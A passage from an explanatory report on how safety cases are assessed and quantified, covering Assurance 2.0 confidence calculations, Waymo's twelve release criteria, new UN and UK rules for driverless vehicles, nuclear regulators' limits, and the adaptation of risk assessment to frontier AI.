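The result looks reassuring, although the assessor is almost certain that the shuttle is unsafe for pedestrians.

More elaborate methods can have the same fault. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques. They changed details in the proposers' examples and got implausible results from nine. The other three had no worked example suitable for such a test.

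In one case, an argument covered 21 hazards and the calculated support for the safety claim was 80%. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence about one hazard was strongly unfavourable, the support fell only to 77%. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the support fell to 8%. With another technique, reducing an assessor's confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% would reduce their confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

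These examples show that the techniques can fail, but not how often they would mislead an assessor in practice. Graydon and Holloway argue that those who propose a technique have to show that it works. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used it both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate.

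Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, uses probability only after assessors have accepted the argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that assessors are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. The sub-claims must together guarantee the claim above them, not just make it likely. For example, if the shuttle's developers argue hazard by hazard, they must also support a "side-claim" that they have identified every hazard and considered how hazards combine. Assessors search for doubts about the argument, called defeaters, and the developers must answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

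The assessors can then calculate their confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, choose the formula according to how the sub-claims are related. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, which could be dangerous if a fault activated it. A separate analysis of the code gives 90% confidence in the same claim. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is:

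0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence in the claim is therefore 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this figure by 0.9 and get just under 90%. This multiplication is questionable because the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second analysis that finds no problem should not weaken the first. Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for completely overlapping evidence would leave confidence at 95%.

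Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject a badly supported argument before calculating anything. The shuttle's safety case would fail at that stage because of the pedestrian hazard. This reply answers the extreme counterexamples, but it makes the result depend on whether assessors can find the serious doubts and agree on them, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not test.

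They also no longer recommend their earlier method for general use. It multiplied together the confidence in each sub-claim, so large arguments always scored badly. An argument that depended on 100 independent claims, each 99% certain, would have a confidence of only 37%.

They now see the number mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would be worth its cost. Assessors can also use it to adjust a risk figure. Suppose they are 95% confident in the argument for the shuttle's 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile, and think the rate would be 10⁻⁶ if the argument were wrong:

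0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

The expected collision rate is six times the figure in the safety case. As in Strigini's similar calculation, most of the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. Waymo does not sort them into numerical criteria and judgements, so the classification in the last column below is based on how each one is worded.

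| Criterion | What reviewers examine | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Likelihood and worst plausible severity of each cause of a hazard, against risk targets; quality of the analysis | Both |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Judgement |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes a measurable check; the risk from any that do not | Both |
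| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Performance when other road users create a conflict, scored against a reference model such as an attentive human driver | Numerical |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark | Mainly numerical |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Numerical |
| 7. Rules of the road | Test scores and violation rates, plus a review of selected events | Both |
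| 8. Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others, together with results from the other criteria | Mainly judgement |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury; confidence that few such situations remain unknown | Both |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug; the share of bugs dealt with | Both |
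| 11. Risk management | Likelihood and severity of the risks from missing or inadequate requirements; whether staff resolve them on time | Both |
| 12. Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, and whether to suspend some or all operations | Judgement |

Some of the criteria concern the car's performance, and others concern whether staff have completed their safety work. Favarò and colleagues combine the results by judgement because they do not think anyone can currently add up so many kinds of risk into one reliable total.

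Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each review cycle, which makes it harder to relax a target after seeing a bad result.

At Waymo, no criterion automatically outranks the others, and no formal rule determines which of them can block a release. A single failed indicator seldom decides whether a version is released, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked releases or restricted cars already in service. The board can therefore approve a version that prevents serious crashes but slightly exceeds its target for slow driving. However, good results could also outweigh a bad one. Koopman and Widen want to prevent this by requiring a system to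 meet every constraint.

The board can also approve a version with restrictions. It can, for example, exclude dense fog, introduce the version gradually, or limit the fleet's mileage in total and in each city. A mileage limit also limits the expected harm if the predicted rate is wrong. If the shuttle's operator approved a new version for one million miles, the expected number of collisions would be 0.01 at the predicted rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, the expected number would still be only one before the next review.

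Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company carries out this analysis before it releases software updates that affect safety, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicle models. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) had already stated that the company delays a change until it has dealt with any critical problems found in the review.

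All of this is the company's own account. Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who develop the methods, and it has a further independent reviewer who also works inside the company. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They also warn that the criteria are not sufficient by themselves. Without the targets or the results of an actual review, outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is.

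If Waymo used the review process it describes for the software release that led to the school-bus violations, that process can miss important problems. The release came a few months after Waymo published its review criteria. The fault involved a conflict between two of these criteria, since a car that waits behind a school bus obeys the rules of the road but may hold up traffic.

### What regulators require

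On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for managing safety).

The forum approved identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the first, which dates from 1958, accept vehicles approved in any other member country without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement but took part in the vote under the second. Under that agreement, the rules bind manufacturers only once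 a country has put them into its own law.

Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to a summary of the proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must also present a safety case for the whole driving task, monitor their vehicles after release and report problems. The January 2026 draft required a system to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

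Neither standard is numerical. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on a safety case instead of one fixed measure of performance. A manufacturer can include a collision rate in its safety case, but an assessor must judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough. National authorities could apply the same words differently, so the working party has been preparing guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to expect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the working party planned to consider in September 2026.

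Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The second, which resembles positive risk balance, is that their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government sought evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

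Nuclear regulators have long dealt with parts whose failure rates nobody can justify from experience, such as a reactor's pressure vessel. Too few vessels have failed to give a reliable rate, and a sudden failure could overwhelm the other protections. In the 2014 edition of its *Safety Assessment Principles*, ONR asks for an especially strong engineering case that such a part is as free of defects as possible and can tolerate any that remain. For software on which safety depends heavily, ONR expects evidence of high-quality development and a separate, independent examination of the finished product.

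ONR also says that operators should generally not claim that common-cause failures will defeat a protection less than once in 100,000 demands, and that complex or novel systems may need a more cautious figure. The shuttle's first estimate implied that the detector and the backup brake would both fail once in a million braking situations. A limit of one in 100,000 would have raised the estimated collision rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per mile, which happens to match the corrected figure. The limit is judged rather than measured, but it stops an operator from claiming an extremely low risk merely by multiplying small probabilities.

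### General-purpose AI

Some researchers want to extend probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI, such as large language models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) asks assessors to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm in society, estimate bands of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions. The main objection is that such estimates are unreliable, since these models have many uses and there is little or no record of the worst harms. For this reason, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use limits on risk to help set limits on a model's capabilities, and base decisions mainly on the capability limits, which are easier to test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, partly because it addresses Graydon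 and Holloway's criticisms. One of its examples is a claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. This depends on several steps, including detecting new kinds of cyberattack within a day. Every step has to succeed, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider it appropriate here to multiply the confidence in each step. If assessors were 90% confident in each of three independent steps, they would be 73% confident in the claim, but the 90% figures would still be largely opinion.
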